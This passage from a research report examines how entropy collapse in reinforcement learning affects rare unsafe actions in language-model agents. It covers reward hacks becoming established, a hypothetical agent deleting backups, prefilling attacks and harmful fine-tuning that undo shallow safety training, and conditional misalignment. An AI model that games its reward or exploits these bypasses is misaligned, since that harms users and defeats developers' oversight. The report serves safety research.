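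Sampling makes it unpredictable when a run will learn the hack. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points led to the honest approach within the planned number of steps when training used the exact gradient. When training used small groups of samples instead, a few runs from the same starting points happened to sample the hack early and learned it. Other runs might not sample it before training ends.

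Sampling a hack early in training has an especially large effect on a task that the policy can't solve honestly. The other rollouts in the group all fail, so without the hack the group would have no learning signal. In a group of eight, the single successful hack gets an advantage of +2.65. On an easy task where most honest attempts also succeed, the hack's advantage is much smaller and no larger than theirs. This suggests that a rare hack is most likely to become established on hard tasks, although Geodesic's model uses average rewards and doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones.

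Geodesic stresses that the model is a source of intuitions, not proof that language models behave this way. A hack could spread faster than the equation predicts because tasks share weights, so success on one task makes similar hacks more likely on others. Penalties for related behaviour could also slow its spread. But if a hack gets more reward than honest work, a long period without hacking in the rollouts is weak evidence that it won't appear later in the same run.

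## Methods that keep entropy up, and their effect on unsafe branches

Most remedies for entropy collapse change which token probabilities an update can alter and by how much. On mathematics tasks, they mostly preserve coverage and do less to improve average accuracy. None of the studies of these methods measured unsafe actions, so claims about rare unsafe branches are inferences from the update rules. Based on those rules, several of the methods appear to help any rare branch that earns reward, whether safe or unsafe, and some also appear to weaken the penalties on rare branches.

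### Moving the clipping bounds

The simplest remedy is clip-higher, which raises only the upper clipping bound. The usual upper bound of 0.2 restricts how much a rare token's probability can rise in an update, but has practically no effect on likely tokens. *DAPO* set the upper bound to 0.28 and kept the lower bound at 0.2. For a token sampled at probability 0.01, this raises the limit only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the difference compounds. If each batch raises a rewarded token's probability exactly to the limit, the token needs 22 batches to climb from 1% to 50% under the old bound and 16 under the new one.

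The *DAPO* experiments added one technique at a time. Clip-higher raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38, which is weak evidence about accuracy because the test has only 30 problems. Clip-higher's effect on entropy was much clearer. *DAPO* kept the lower clipping bound unchanged because loosening it would let penalties reduce the probability of rare tokens to almost zero. Dynamic sampling, added later, raised the score from 42 to 50 by replacing groups in which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed.

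Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that clipping at the upper bound lowers entropy and clipping at the lower bound raises it. To isolate the effect of clipping, they trained a small Qwen model on random rewards, which carry no learning signal. With both bounds at 0.2, entropy still fell, because clipping at the upper bound had the stronger effect.

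Both bounds act mainly on rare tokens, so the upper bound stops rare tokens from becoming more likely and the lower bound stops them from becoming less likely. For example, adding 0.3 to a token's logit multiplies a 1% probability by 1.35, which is above the upper bound, but raises a 99% probability only to 99.3%. Subtracting 0.3 multiplies the 1% by 0.74, which is below the lower bound, but lowers the 99% only to 98.7%.

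The proof assumes that one token dominates the distribution, as is usually the case in language models. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the top token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% of positions after 360 steps. Clipping had no such effect on a randomly initialised model, whose predictions were close to uniform.

The proof also uses simplified update rules, so Park and colleagues tested the bounds with the AdamW optimiser. They copied a model and its optimiser state after one update, then applied the next update with each bound on or off. The lower bound raised entropy by about 0.0005 nats and the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0016.

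They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with real rewards, three times per setting. Removing the upper bound raised average pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy stayed at about 38%. Removing the lower bound instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2%. Across 15 combinations of the two bounds on a smaller model, entropy correlated closely with pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

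### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Clip-higher changes the rule for every token. Cui and colleagues, who derived the covariance formula for entropy, instead intervene on the few tokens with the largest covariances. For each token $y_i$ in a batch, they compute

$$\text{Cov}(y_i) = \big(\log \pi(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(A_i - \overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars mean averages over all the tokens in the batch. Clip-Cov picks a random sample of the tokens whose covariance lies within a set range and removes them from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings, which use a range of 1 to 5 and remove 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov ranks the tokens instead and adds a KL penalty to those at the top, which pulls them back towards the probabilities they had at sampling time. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which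 uses KL-Cov as a baseline, penalises the top 0.02% with a weight of 1.

The original results appear in *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for verl, an open library for this kind of training. The averages below cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B average (%) | 32B average (%) | 7B AIME 2025 (%) | 32B AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 9.6 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 11.5 | 22.3 |
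| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 15.8 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 12.9 | 30.8 |

Both methods helped the larger model more. Once entropy had levelled off under GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they set and the score, so the gains don't show that more entropy is better.

Clip-Cov's formula suggests that it often doesn't restrain likely tokens that training keeps rewarding, contrary to the description in *What Broke & Why*. A log-probability can't exceed zero, and the batch average is roughly minus the policy entropy, so at an entropy of 0.25 nats even a certain token's log-probability is only 0.25 above average. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65. Multiplying the two gives a covariance of at most about 0.66 for a likely, rewarded token, which is below Clip-Cov's minimum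 of 1. A token with probability 1% in a rollout with advantage −0.58 has a covariance of about 2.5, which is above that minimum.

So once entropy is low, Clip-Cov mainly removes penalties on rare tokens, much as the lower clipping bound does. Yu and colleagues point out that penalised rare tokens can also have large covariances. In their trained models, the top 1% of tokens held 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in failed rollouts, but 5% to 18% in successful ones. This fits the arithmetic, although it measures how concentrated the covariance is within each kind of rollout, not which kind has more of it.

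### Entropy bonuses and targets

An older approach adds an entropy bonus, $\alpha H(\pi_\theta)$, to the training objective, so that the model is rewarded for uncertainty. The coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to choose. In tests by Cui and colleagues, values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than the baselines.

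Verma had the same problem with the search agent from earlier sections. After the first version's entropy collapsed, two versions with an entropy bonus either collapsed again or became incoherent, depending on the coefficient. Verma concludes that no constant bonus can work, because the downward pressure on entropy changes during training and the bonus doesn't. That is a little too strong, since Cui and colleagues found one stable setting, but the workable range seems narrow. Groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward may make the problem worse, because their advantages are zero and they train the model only on the bonus.

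Verma's fourth version used clip-higher, which only delayed the collapse. The fifth added Clip-Cov, and its entropy settled slowly from about 0.73 to about 0.64 nats over 750 steps. Evidence from agents is rare, but this evidence is weak. The reported gains between steps 500 and 750 were 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points on tests of about 36 questions, which amount to three more correct answers on one test and two on the other. The fifth version was still the best of its family on a 500-question test, but a run without Clip-Cov also kept its entropy up, with erratic accuracy, and a later run with Clip-Cov collapsed to very short responses.

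Entropy can also rise undesirably without an entropy bonus. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so each token in a long rollout counts for less. *DAPO* found that this penalised long stretches of gibberish too weakly, and both entropy and response length grew. Giving every token in the batch equal weight fixed this. For an agent, standard GRPO's averaging would also dilute the penalty on a single unsafe step in a long episode.

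An adaptive target avoids having to choose a fixed coefficient. In the version that Jin and colleagues used, training sets a target entropy $\delta$ and adjusts the coefficient $c_k$ after every step $k$:

$$c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } H_k \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta$ is a small constant, and the bonus applies only while entropy is below the target. Average accuracy on mathematics was 45.4% when the target was the model's starting entropy of 0.37 nats, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. A target of 0.2 nats gave 43.1%, so keeping entropy up did not reliably improve accuracy.

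### Changing how much a success counts

Rewarding likely tokens is the main cause of collapse, so another remedy is to reward them less. Jin and colleagues multiply the loss on every token with a positive advantage by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and leave the penalties at full strength. They tried three schedules:

- The stage-based version keeps $\lambda$ at 0 for the first half of training and then raises it steadily to 1.
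- The epoch-wise version raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 over successive passes through the data.
- The entropy-guided version starts at 0, adds 0.05 after each step in which entropy is above 0.2 nats, and subtracts 0.05 when it is below.

The third version held entropy close to its target and had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, 45.7%, but this was only 0.7 points above GRPO. A much cruder method, which ignored a small random subset of the tokens with positive advantages, reached 44.9%, about the same as Clip-Cov. Careful token selection may therefore matter less for accuracy than the papers proposing it suggest.

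Fan and colleagues instead change how much each prompt counts. Their advantage calibration multiplies the advantage of every correct rollout by the number of incorrect rollouts in its group:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i\,(G - n_+)$$

where $n_+$ is the number of correct rollouts. In a group of eight, this doubles the advantages of the successes when six rollouts are correct and multiplies them by six when two are. Wrong rollouts keep their original advantages, because many contain partly correct reasoning or simply ran out of space.

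Across three Qwen3 models, average pass@8 was 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than the best of four baselines, and average accuracy was between 0 and 1 point higher. These figures use each method's best checkpoint from a run, which probably overstates the performance of every method.

The method's gains more likely come from giving hard prompts a larger share of the update than from the mechanism Fan and colleagues propose. They want to keep the factor $Z'$ small because their formula divides the probability of every unsampled branch by it. But their multiplier is never below 1 in a group that has any signal, so it makes $Z'$ larger. In the earlier example with six correct rollouts, $Z'$ rises from 1.31 to 1.89.

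Their second remedy changes the sampling. A separate memory network learns to predict the outputs that training has already sampled. When the policy generates new rollouts, the sampler subtracts a multiple of the network's logits from the policy's own:

$$\tilde{f}(x,y) = f_\theta(x,y) - \mu\, f_\phi(x,y)$$

In the rollouts, frequently seen outputs become less likely and neglected ones more likely. With $\mu = 0.5$ and a 1.7-billion-parameter memory network, this raised pass@8 by 0.35 to 1.24 points on four benchmarks when added to *DAPO* and the advantage calibration. Rollouts also took about five times as much compute, so Fan and colleagues treat it as optional.

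### Comparisons between the methods

Jin and colleagues report the broadest results for a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained with most of these methods. Their mathematics scores are averages over five benchmarks. The last column averages a coding test and an instruction-following test, neither of which was part of the training.

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Mathematics pass@64 (%) | Other tasks, pass@64 (%) |
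|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Clip-higher | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 51.6 |
| Adaptive target of 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.19 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 50.0 |
| Penalties only | 0.88 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

Every method that kept entropy up had better coverage than GRPO on mathematics and worse coverage on the other tasks. The two methods with the highest entropy had the worst coverage on those other tasks. Higher entropy in training therefore doesn't guarantee better coverage on tasks outside mathematics. This matters for safety too, because an agent's unsafe actions often occur in situations that its training tasks didn't include.

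Yu and colleagues compared six objectives on two model sizes, and no objective did best on both. Clip-Cov had the highest average over five benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 27.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov had the highest average, at 35.7%, and Clip-Cov had the lowest, at 28.6%. None of these rankings is secure, because there was only one run per objective and the test sets were small. On one benchmark, KL-Cov's lead of 12.5 points over *DAPO* amounts to five problems out of 40.

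Models trained with GTPO, whose entropy fell close to zero, stayed accurate but lost coverage. At 7 billion parameters, the GTPO model scored within a point of the GRPO model on MATH500 with one answer per problem. But GTPO had the lowest pass@64 reported at both model sizes, and it kept only about 85% of the starting model's effective number of distinct correct methods.

The worst failure occurred in the larger model trained with Clip-Cov, a method meant to prevent entropy collapse. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the model's score on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, and it stayed near zero. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most groups had no learning signal. Clip-Cov also had no tokens to act on in most updates, so it could do little to help the model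 recover. Clip-Cov therefore can't be relied on to prevent such a failure, though a single run can't show that it caused this one.

### Clipping and a rare unsafe branch

Clip-higher affects only tokens with positive advantages, so it never weakens a penalty. It can help raise an unsafe token's probability whenever the rollout scores above its group's average. This happens if the reward program fails to detect the unsafe action, or detects it but penalizes it less than an ordinary failure. If each batch raises such a token's probability to the clipping limit, going from 0.01% to 50% takes 47 batches with the usual upper bound and 35 with clip-higher. Developers who adopt clip-higher to find rare good solutions also let rare reward hacks become more likely with each batch than the usual bound would allow.

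The lower bound matters when the reward program does catch the action. Suppose a single token starts the unsafe branch and every rollout that contains it gets a penalty. At the usual bound of 0.2, the gradient stops lowering the token's probability in each batch once it has fallen by 20%. Going from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ then takes about 41 batches that contain the token, since $0.8^{41}$ is roughly one in 9,400.

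Batches that contain the unsafe token become rarer as the penalty lowers its probability. With 8,192 rollouts per batch, as in *DAPO*, and the unsafe action available in every rollout, collecting 41 such batches takes about 490 batches on average. The first 31 arrive within about 72 batches, and the last ten take more than 400. If only one task in a hundred offers the unsafe action, the total rises to about 46,000 batches, far more than in any of the runs described here.

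These figures are rough. Many updates change a token's probability by less than 20%, and updates to other tokens can push it past the bound. A branch's probability can also fall faster if several of its tokens become less likely together, or if penalties on similar actions carry over to it.

Loosening the lower bound to 0.28 would cut the 41 batches to about 28. But when Jin and colleagues tried that bound, entropy collapsed more severely than in any of their other clipping experiments, and a collapsed policy would probably sample the unsafe token less often. One option, which none of these studies tried, is to loosen the bound for rollouts that the reward program has flagged as unsafe and keep the usual bound for ordinary mistakes.

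### How the other methods treat penalties

Clip-Cov would rarely cancel the penalty on any given unsafe token. In the first training step that Cui and colleagues measured, probably 1% to 2% of tokens had covariances above 1, and Clip-Cov removes only 0.02% of all tokens from the update. It also never selects tokens with covariances above 5. A token with 1% probability in the only failed rollout in a group of eight has a covariance of about 11.5, so it receives the full penalty.

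KL-Cov would almost certainly select that token, because it picks the tokens with the highest covariances. How far the token's probability then falls depends on the size of the advantage. The pseudocode from Cui and colleagues measures divergence by the absolute change in log-probability. With an advantage of −2.65, the pull back towards the old probability balances the downward push from the advantage only when the token has fallen to 38% of its sampled value. The published form of KL-Cov has no clipping, so the probability can fall further per batch than the usual lower clipping bound allows.

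If most of the group also failed, the unsafe rollout's advantage may be only −0.58. KL-Cov's pull back is then stronger than the penalty, so a selected token's probability hardly changes. KL-Cov would therefore protect rare unsafe actions mainly on hard tasks, where most honest attempts fail too.

An entropy bonus favours rare branches more directly. If each branch is a single action and training reaches the best possible policy, the probability of branch $y$ is proportional to $e^{R(y)/\alpha}$, where $R(y)$ is the branch's reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. An unsafe branch that earns the same reward as a safe one therefore ends up equally likely, however rare it was at first, whereas a KL penalty would keep the starting odds. If the unsafe branch earns 1 less than the safe one, its odds are about 1 to 22,000 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and negligible at $\alpha = 0.005$.

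In practice, entropy bonuses apply to individual tokens, and training stops long before it reaches this optimum, so the formula shows only the direction in which a bonus pushes the policy. It still suggests that an entropy bonus is risky when the reward program gives safe and unsafe branches the same score.

Positive-advantage reweighting appears safer in theory because it leaves penalties at full strength and slows the growth of any unsafe branch that earns reward. It also reduces the drift of unsampled branches. In the earlier example where the policy was mostly right, the first step lowered an unsampled branch's log-probability by 0.22 times the learning rate. Removing the reward for successes reduces that fall to 0.14 times the learning rate. When the policy was mostly wrong, the same change reduces the rise from 0.22 to 0.07. But training with penalties alone left entropy at 0.88 nats,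 the highest in the table, and a policy that uncertain may take many other rare actions.

The advantage calibration from Fan and colleagues carries the opposite risk. If a group of eight contains a single success, the method raises that success's advantage sevenfold, from 2.65 to about 18.5. On a task that the policy can't solve honestly, the success could well be a hack. The calibration would then amplify a rare hack in the situation where it already gets its largest advantage.

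The memory network is different because it changes which outputs are sampled during training without directly changing the policy. Suppose an unsafe action has a probability of 0.01% and the memory network has learned to match the policy. With $\mu = 0.5$, the sampler draws actions in proportion to the square root of their probability, so the unsafe action appears in about 1% of rollouts. If the update corrects exactly for the altered sampling, each of these rollouts gets about a hundredth of the usual weight. The expected penalty is the same, but it comes in smaller, more frequent updates. The memory network steers sampling toward unfamiliar outputs in general, and most of these are harmless, so methods that learn to sample bad outputs specifically should waste fewer rollouts.

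### More penalties, but more unsafe actions

Keeping entropy up can make unsafe behaviour appear more often in training, where it can be penalised. In a batch of 8,192 rollouts, a branch with a probability of 1% appears about 82 times on average, and one with a probability of 0.01% appears less than once. But if the policy were deployed with the same probabilities, it would also take the 1% branch about 10,000 times in a million tasks, compared with about 100 times for the 0.01% branch.

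The extra penalties don't make up for this in the simple model from the previous section, where an unsafe action's probability $p$ falls at a rate of about $2p^2$. An action that starts at 1% must first fall to 0.01%, and from there it falls no faster than one that started at 0.01%. After 5,000 units of training time, the first is at about 0.01% and the second at 0.005%. In this model, raising a bad action's probability in order to penalise it more often never leaves it rarer than it would otherwise have been.

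The argument for higher entropy therefore depends on generalisation through shared weights. Dozens of penalised rollouts per batch, showing the same kind of unsafe action in different settings, might be more likely than an occasional example to teach the policy to avoid the whole class, including versions it has never sampled. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on unsafe actions.

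Developers could also try to get the benefit early and avoid the drawback later. One possible template is the stage-based version of reweighting, which trains only on penalties in the first half and brings rewards back in the second, when entropy falls again. An unsafe action would then receive most of its penalties while it was still common enough to sample. Its probability would also fall in the second half because the policy was becoming more certain of other actions, so you couldn't tell from a low final rate how much of the fall came from the penalties.

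## What it means for an unsafe branch to be removed

Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a project's backups early in training when the disk fills up, but by the end of training no rollout shows it deleting them. The agent may have learned not to delete backups, or it may have settled on one way of working that keeps the disk from filling up, such as building in small temporary folders and clearing them as it goes.

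### Three meanings of "removed"

"Removed" could mean any of these:

1. The branch is improbable from the start of an episode.
2. The branch is improbable even in the state where it becomes tempting, which here is a full disk.
3. The branch stays improbable in that state after modest changes to the temperature, the wording or the model's training.

If the agent deletes backups only when the disk is full, then

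$$P(\text{delete}) = P(\text{disk fills}) \times P(\text{delete} \mid \text{disk full})$$

The product is tiny if either factor is tiny, so two very different agents can have the same rate of deletion.

| | Agent that learned not to delete | Agent that keeps the disk from filling |
|---|---|---|
| Disk fills during an episode | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Deletes backups once the disk is full | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 |
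| Deletes backups, from the start of an episode | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Same, if 1% of episodes start with a full disk | about 1 in 96,000 | about 1 in 200 |

Counting deletions during training would not distinguish these agents. But if another program fills the disk in 1% of deployed episodes, the second agent deletes backups about 500 times as often as in training, while the first agent's deletion rate hardly changes.

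Developers can tell the two apart by starting some episodes with a full disk. If the model takes the unsafe action in half of those episodes, developers need very few runs to see it. But they have to think of testing a full disk first, and they won't know which state to test for an unsafe action they haven't imagined.

The unsafe branch might still not be removed from the first agent in the third sense. The agent may have seen only one error message during training, and may still delete the backups if the message is worded differently or the folder is called "snapshots". Removal in this sense is a matter of degree, because enough further training could teach any capable agent to delete backups.

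### How deep safety training goes

Chat models provide a well-studied case of an output that is improbable from the start but likely once it has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, split the probability of a harmful response $h$ to a prompt $x$ into its first token and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

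This equation has the same form as the one for the disk. In the extreme case, safety training drives the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never gives the harmful response on its own, but it always completes the response if something else supplies the first token.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, gave no harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, and it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When Qi and colleagues started its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time, and this rose to 57% with the first forty tokens. Starting with a refusal had the opposite effect on the version without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

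Qi and colleagues suggest a cause similar to entropy collapse. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never samples a harmful opening, so reinforcement learning rarely penalises what would follow one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation for supervised training and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses). Even before training, the model can easily predict the rest of a refusal from its start. Tokens that are already likely produce small gradients, so training mostly changes the opening. The paper's theorem assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but their measured probabilities were closer to 0.5. In supervised training, the push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so later tokens would still get about half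 the maximum push on average. The effect is probably real but weaker than the theorem suggests.

Training can also teach a model to recover from a harmful start, though. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful response, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42% to 3%. With forty tokens, it fell from 57% to 4.5%. This is like training the coding agent in episodes that begin with a full disk.

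Papers on later methods report similar changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Training in stages raised the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. If those are natural logarithms, each unsafe token became on average about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model, compared with 27 times under the baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains the model's reasoning about safety with verifiable rewards, also changed the next-token distribution throughout responses to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. A large change isn't necessarily an improvement, so this is weaker evidence than the test with supplied tokens.

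These methods haven't eliminated shallow training, which *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes as the known condition of current models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal that a response is harmful persists and even strengthens as the response continues, so the cause doesn't seem to be a failure to recognise harm once a response is under way.

All of these studies concern refusals in chat, so applying them to agents is an inference. Agents are worse off in one respect, because they can run into a problem such as a full disk without any tampering, whereas somebody usually has to tamper with a chat model's response to give it a harmful opening.

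### Erased or bypassed

Whether an unsafe branch has been removed in the third sense depends partly on what training does inside the model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they had built in or could trace. Fine-tuning rarely changed those abilities. It usually added what they call a wrapper, a small transformation on top of the old ability that made the ability appear lost. Removing a few weights or neurons, or taking a few gradient steps on related data, could restore it.

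Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same in GPT-2 medium, a small language model. They located the weights that promoted toxic words, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21, but the toxic weights hardly changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the model's internal activity so that it triggered those weights less often. They could easily reactivate the toxic weights.

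Larger models can lose safety training just as quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models trained to refuse questions about certain facts recovered those facts almost fully within a few steps of training on similarly worded text. Models that had gone through unlearning, which tries to remove the facts themselves, recovered less. But *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate unlearning methods also leave the information in the model's intermediate layers.

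For comparison, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. These models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Teaching a model an ability it never acquired is evidently much harder than restoring one it has stopped using.

Most of these experiments used supervised training or DPO. Reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples probably erases even less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did for the same performance on the new task. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage to training on the policy's own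 samples. Developers usually welcome the preservation of old behaviour, but it should apply equally to bad habits that the starting model shows only outside the training tasks.

Erasure is the wrong standard for the backup example, though, because a coding agent has to be able to delete files. Training only needs to stop it from choosing to delete backups, and a bypass is good enough if it continues to prevent that choice.

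Whether a bypass lasts depends on what the model is trained on afterwards. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited small models to suppress a memorised secret. Training directly on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, about as quickly as in an unedited model. But after fifty steps of training that didn't involve the secret, its probability was still below 0.3%. Ordinary updates might therefore leave an action suppressed unless they include something close to it.

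Rewording the prompt can be more of a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) built on the finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They took a GPT-4o model trained this way and fine-tuned it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. On the standard questions, harmful answers fell to nearly zero. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the coding data, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

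Mixing the two kinds of data from the start produced a much wider gap. With 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 25% of the time with the Python request. An evaluation without that request would have missed nearly all of the harmful behaviour.

### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about what collapse does to unsafe behaviour has five steps:

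1. Training directly penalises only the behaviour that the policy samples.
2. Entropy collapse reduces the range of behaviour that the policy samples.
3. Some unsafe branches therefore receive few penalties or none.
4. Deployment brings many more episodes than training, and states that training didn't include.
5. Unpenalised branches can therefore reappear.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the first step on a very small scale. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on a single prompt with responses of at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a response containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Two standard algorithms lowered this probability quickly at first, then only a little further.

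Penalising one action can also make similar actions less likely, because they share weights. This is the best reason for optimism, and it must happen to some extent, but how far the effect reaches is much less certain. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, good behaviour learned from ordinary chat carried over only partly to prompts that looked like code. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes supervised training in which teaching a model the reasons for a behaviour generalised better than giving it examples alone. A penalty on a rollout is an example without a reason, so it may be a fairly weak way to teach a general rule.

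The second step is stronger for agents than for short answers, because small reductions in randomness compound over an episode. If an agent takes its most likely action with probability 0.95 at each turn, it does so at all 75 turns in only 2% of episodes. At 0.999 per turn, it does so in 93%. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over more than 75 turns, describes how a single confident early decision can determine which parts of a search the agent can still reach.

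A policy that explores less also finds fewer harmful shortcuts, so entropy collapse isn't simply bad for safety. If deleting backups would earn reward because the task finished and nobody checked the backups, it is better that the policy never tries it. Collapse protects the agent when the reward program would miss a harmful action, for as long as that action stays out of the samples. When the program would catch the action, collapse means fewer penalties. In Geodesic's toy model, the protection only delays the outcome, because a hack with higher reward eventually dominates if training continues.

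Unsampled branches lose probability as the policy grows more confident, but this rescaling affects safe and unsafe branches alike and can reverse on harder tasks. It doesn't teach the policy anything about backups in particular, so it is not a good reason to accept the first two steps and reject the third.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found a comparable effect in a small neural network. One output weakened when only the others were trained, but stronger probes could still detect information about it inside the network. The paper doesn't claim that language models behave the same way.

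On familiar tasks, the deployed policy is largely as narrow as the trained one, so an agent that never filled the disk in training is unlikely to do so for a customer. The only difference is that deployment gives rare branches more chances to appear.

The reply is much weaker for unfamiliar states, because a policy can have low entropy overall and still have high entropy in those states. When the disk is full, the second agent in the table is equally likely to choose either option, an entropy of 0.69 nats, but it reaches that state in only one episode in 50,000.

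A policy can also be narrow and wrong in a new situation. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that mixed twenty behaviours, each answering questions with three of six labels and refusing the rest. After reinforcement learning on three of the labels, the model used a single behaviour nearly every time. It got about 60% of questions right with those labels and none with the other three, although its behaviour was just as predictable on both sets.

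The best evidence against the last step comes from agents. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained tool-using agents with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that most of the safety training survived. This suggests that safe behaviour in agents is less fragile than the chat results imply. But DPO directly lowers the probability of the worse response in each pair, so the safety training explicitly targeted unsafe behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence about branches that training never touched, though it is reassuring about those that training has penalised.

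The argument is therefore strongest for unsafe actions that occur only in unusual states, and weakest for those that closely resemble actions the policy was penalised for. It shows that unsafe actions can return, but not how often they will.

### Why raising the temperature can't settle it

Raising the sampling temperature does not show whether training removed an unsafe action or only hid it, because the action comes back in both cases.

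With two possible outcomes, one of probability $p$, sampling at temperature $T$ gives it the probability

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If $p$ is $10^{-6}$ and $T$ is 2, the result is about $10^{-3}$. The result depends only on the current probability and the temperature, not on how the probability became so low. A one-in-a-million action rises to about one in a thousand whether thousands of penalties pushed it down or it shrank only because its alternative became more likely.

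The test also fails to distinguish the two agents in the table. If we treat the disk filling and the choice to delete as separate two-way outcomes and double the temperature for both, the agent that learned not to delete does delete in about 1 episode in 430, and the agent that keeps the disk from filling deletes in about 1 in 450. Starting both agents with a full disk at the normal temperature does distinguish them, because the first then deletes in 1 episode in 20,000 and the second in 1 in 2.

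Failing to see an unsafe action at high temperature is also not good evidence of safety, because real vocabularies contain so many unlikely tokens that raising the temperature can turn the output into nonsense. Suppose one token has 99% of the probability and 50,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. At temperature 2, the 50,000 unlikely tokens together get about 96%. An unsafe token that started at $10^{-6}$ would reach only about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, and the agent would probably be too incoherent to carry out the rest of the action.

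If customers can raise the temperature, developers need to know what happens when they do. Testing at higher temperatures covers this part of the third meaning, but it can't show whether the policy learned to avoid the action.

### Comparing the unsafe branch with a harmless one

It is more informative to ask whether the unsafe branch lost more probability than a harmless branch that began equally rare. The test below is this report's own proposal, based on the arithmetic of unsampled branches, and none of the studies discussed here has tried it.

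Before training, put the agent in the full-disk state and measure how likely it is to delete the backups. Then find a harmless action with about the same probability in the same state, such as moving old log files to another drive. After training, measure both again and calculate

$$D = \log\frac{u_{\text{after}}}{u_{\text{before}}} - \log\frac{h_{\text{after}}}{h_{\text{before}}}$$

where $u$ is the probability of the unsafe action and $h$ that of the harmless one. Sharpening that leaves both actions unsampled multiplies them by the same factor, so in the simple model it contributes nothing to $D$. A penalty aimed at the unsafe action makes $D$ negative.

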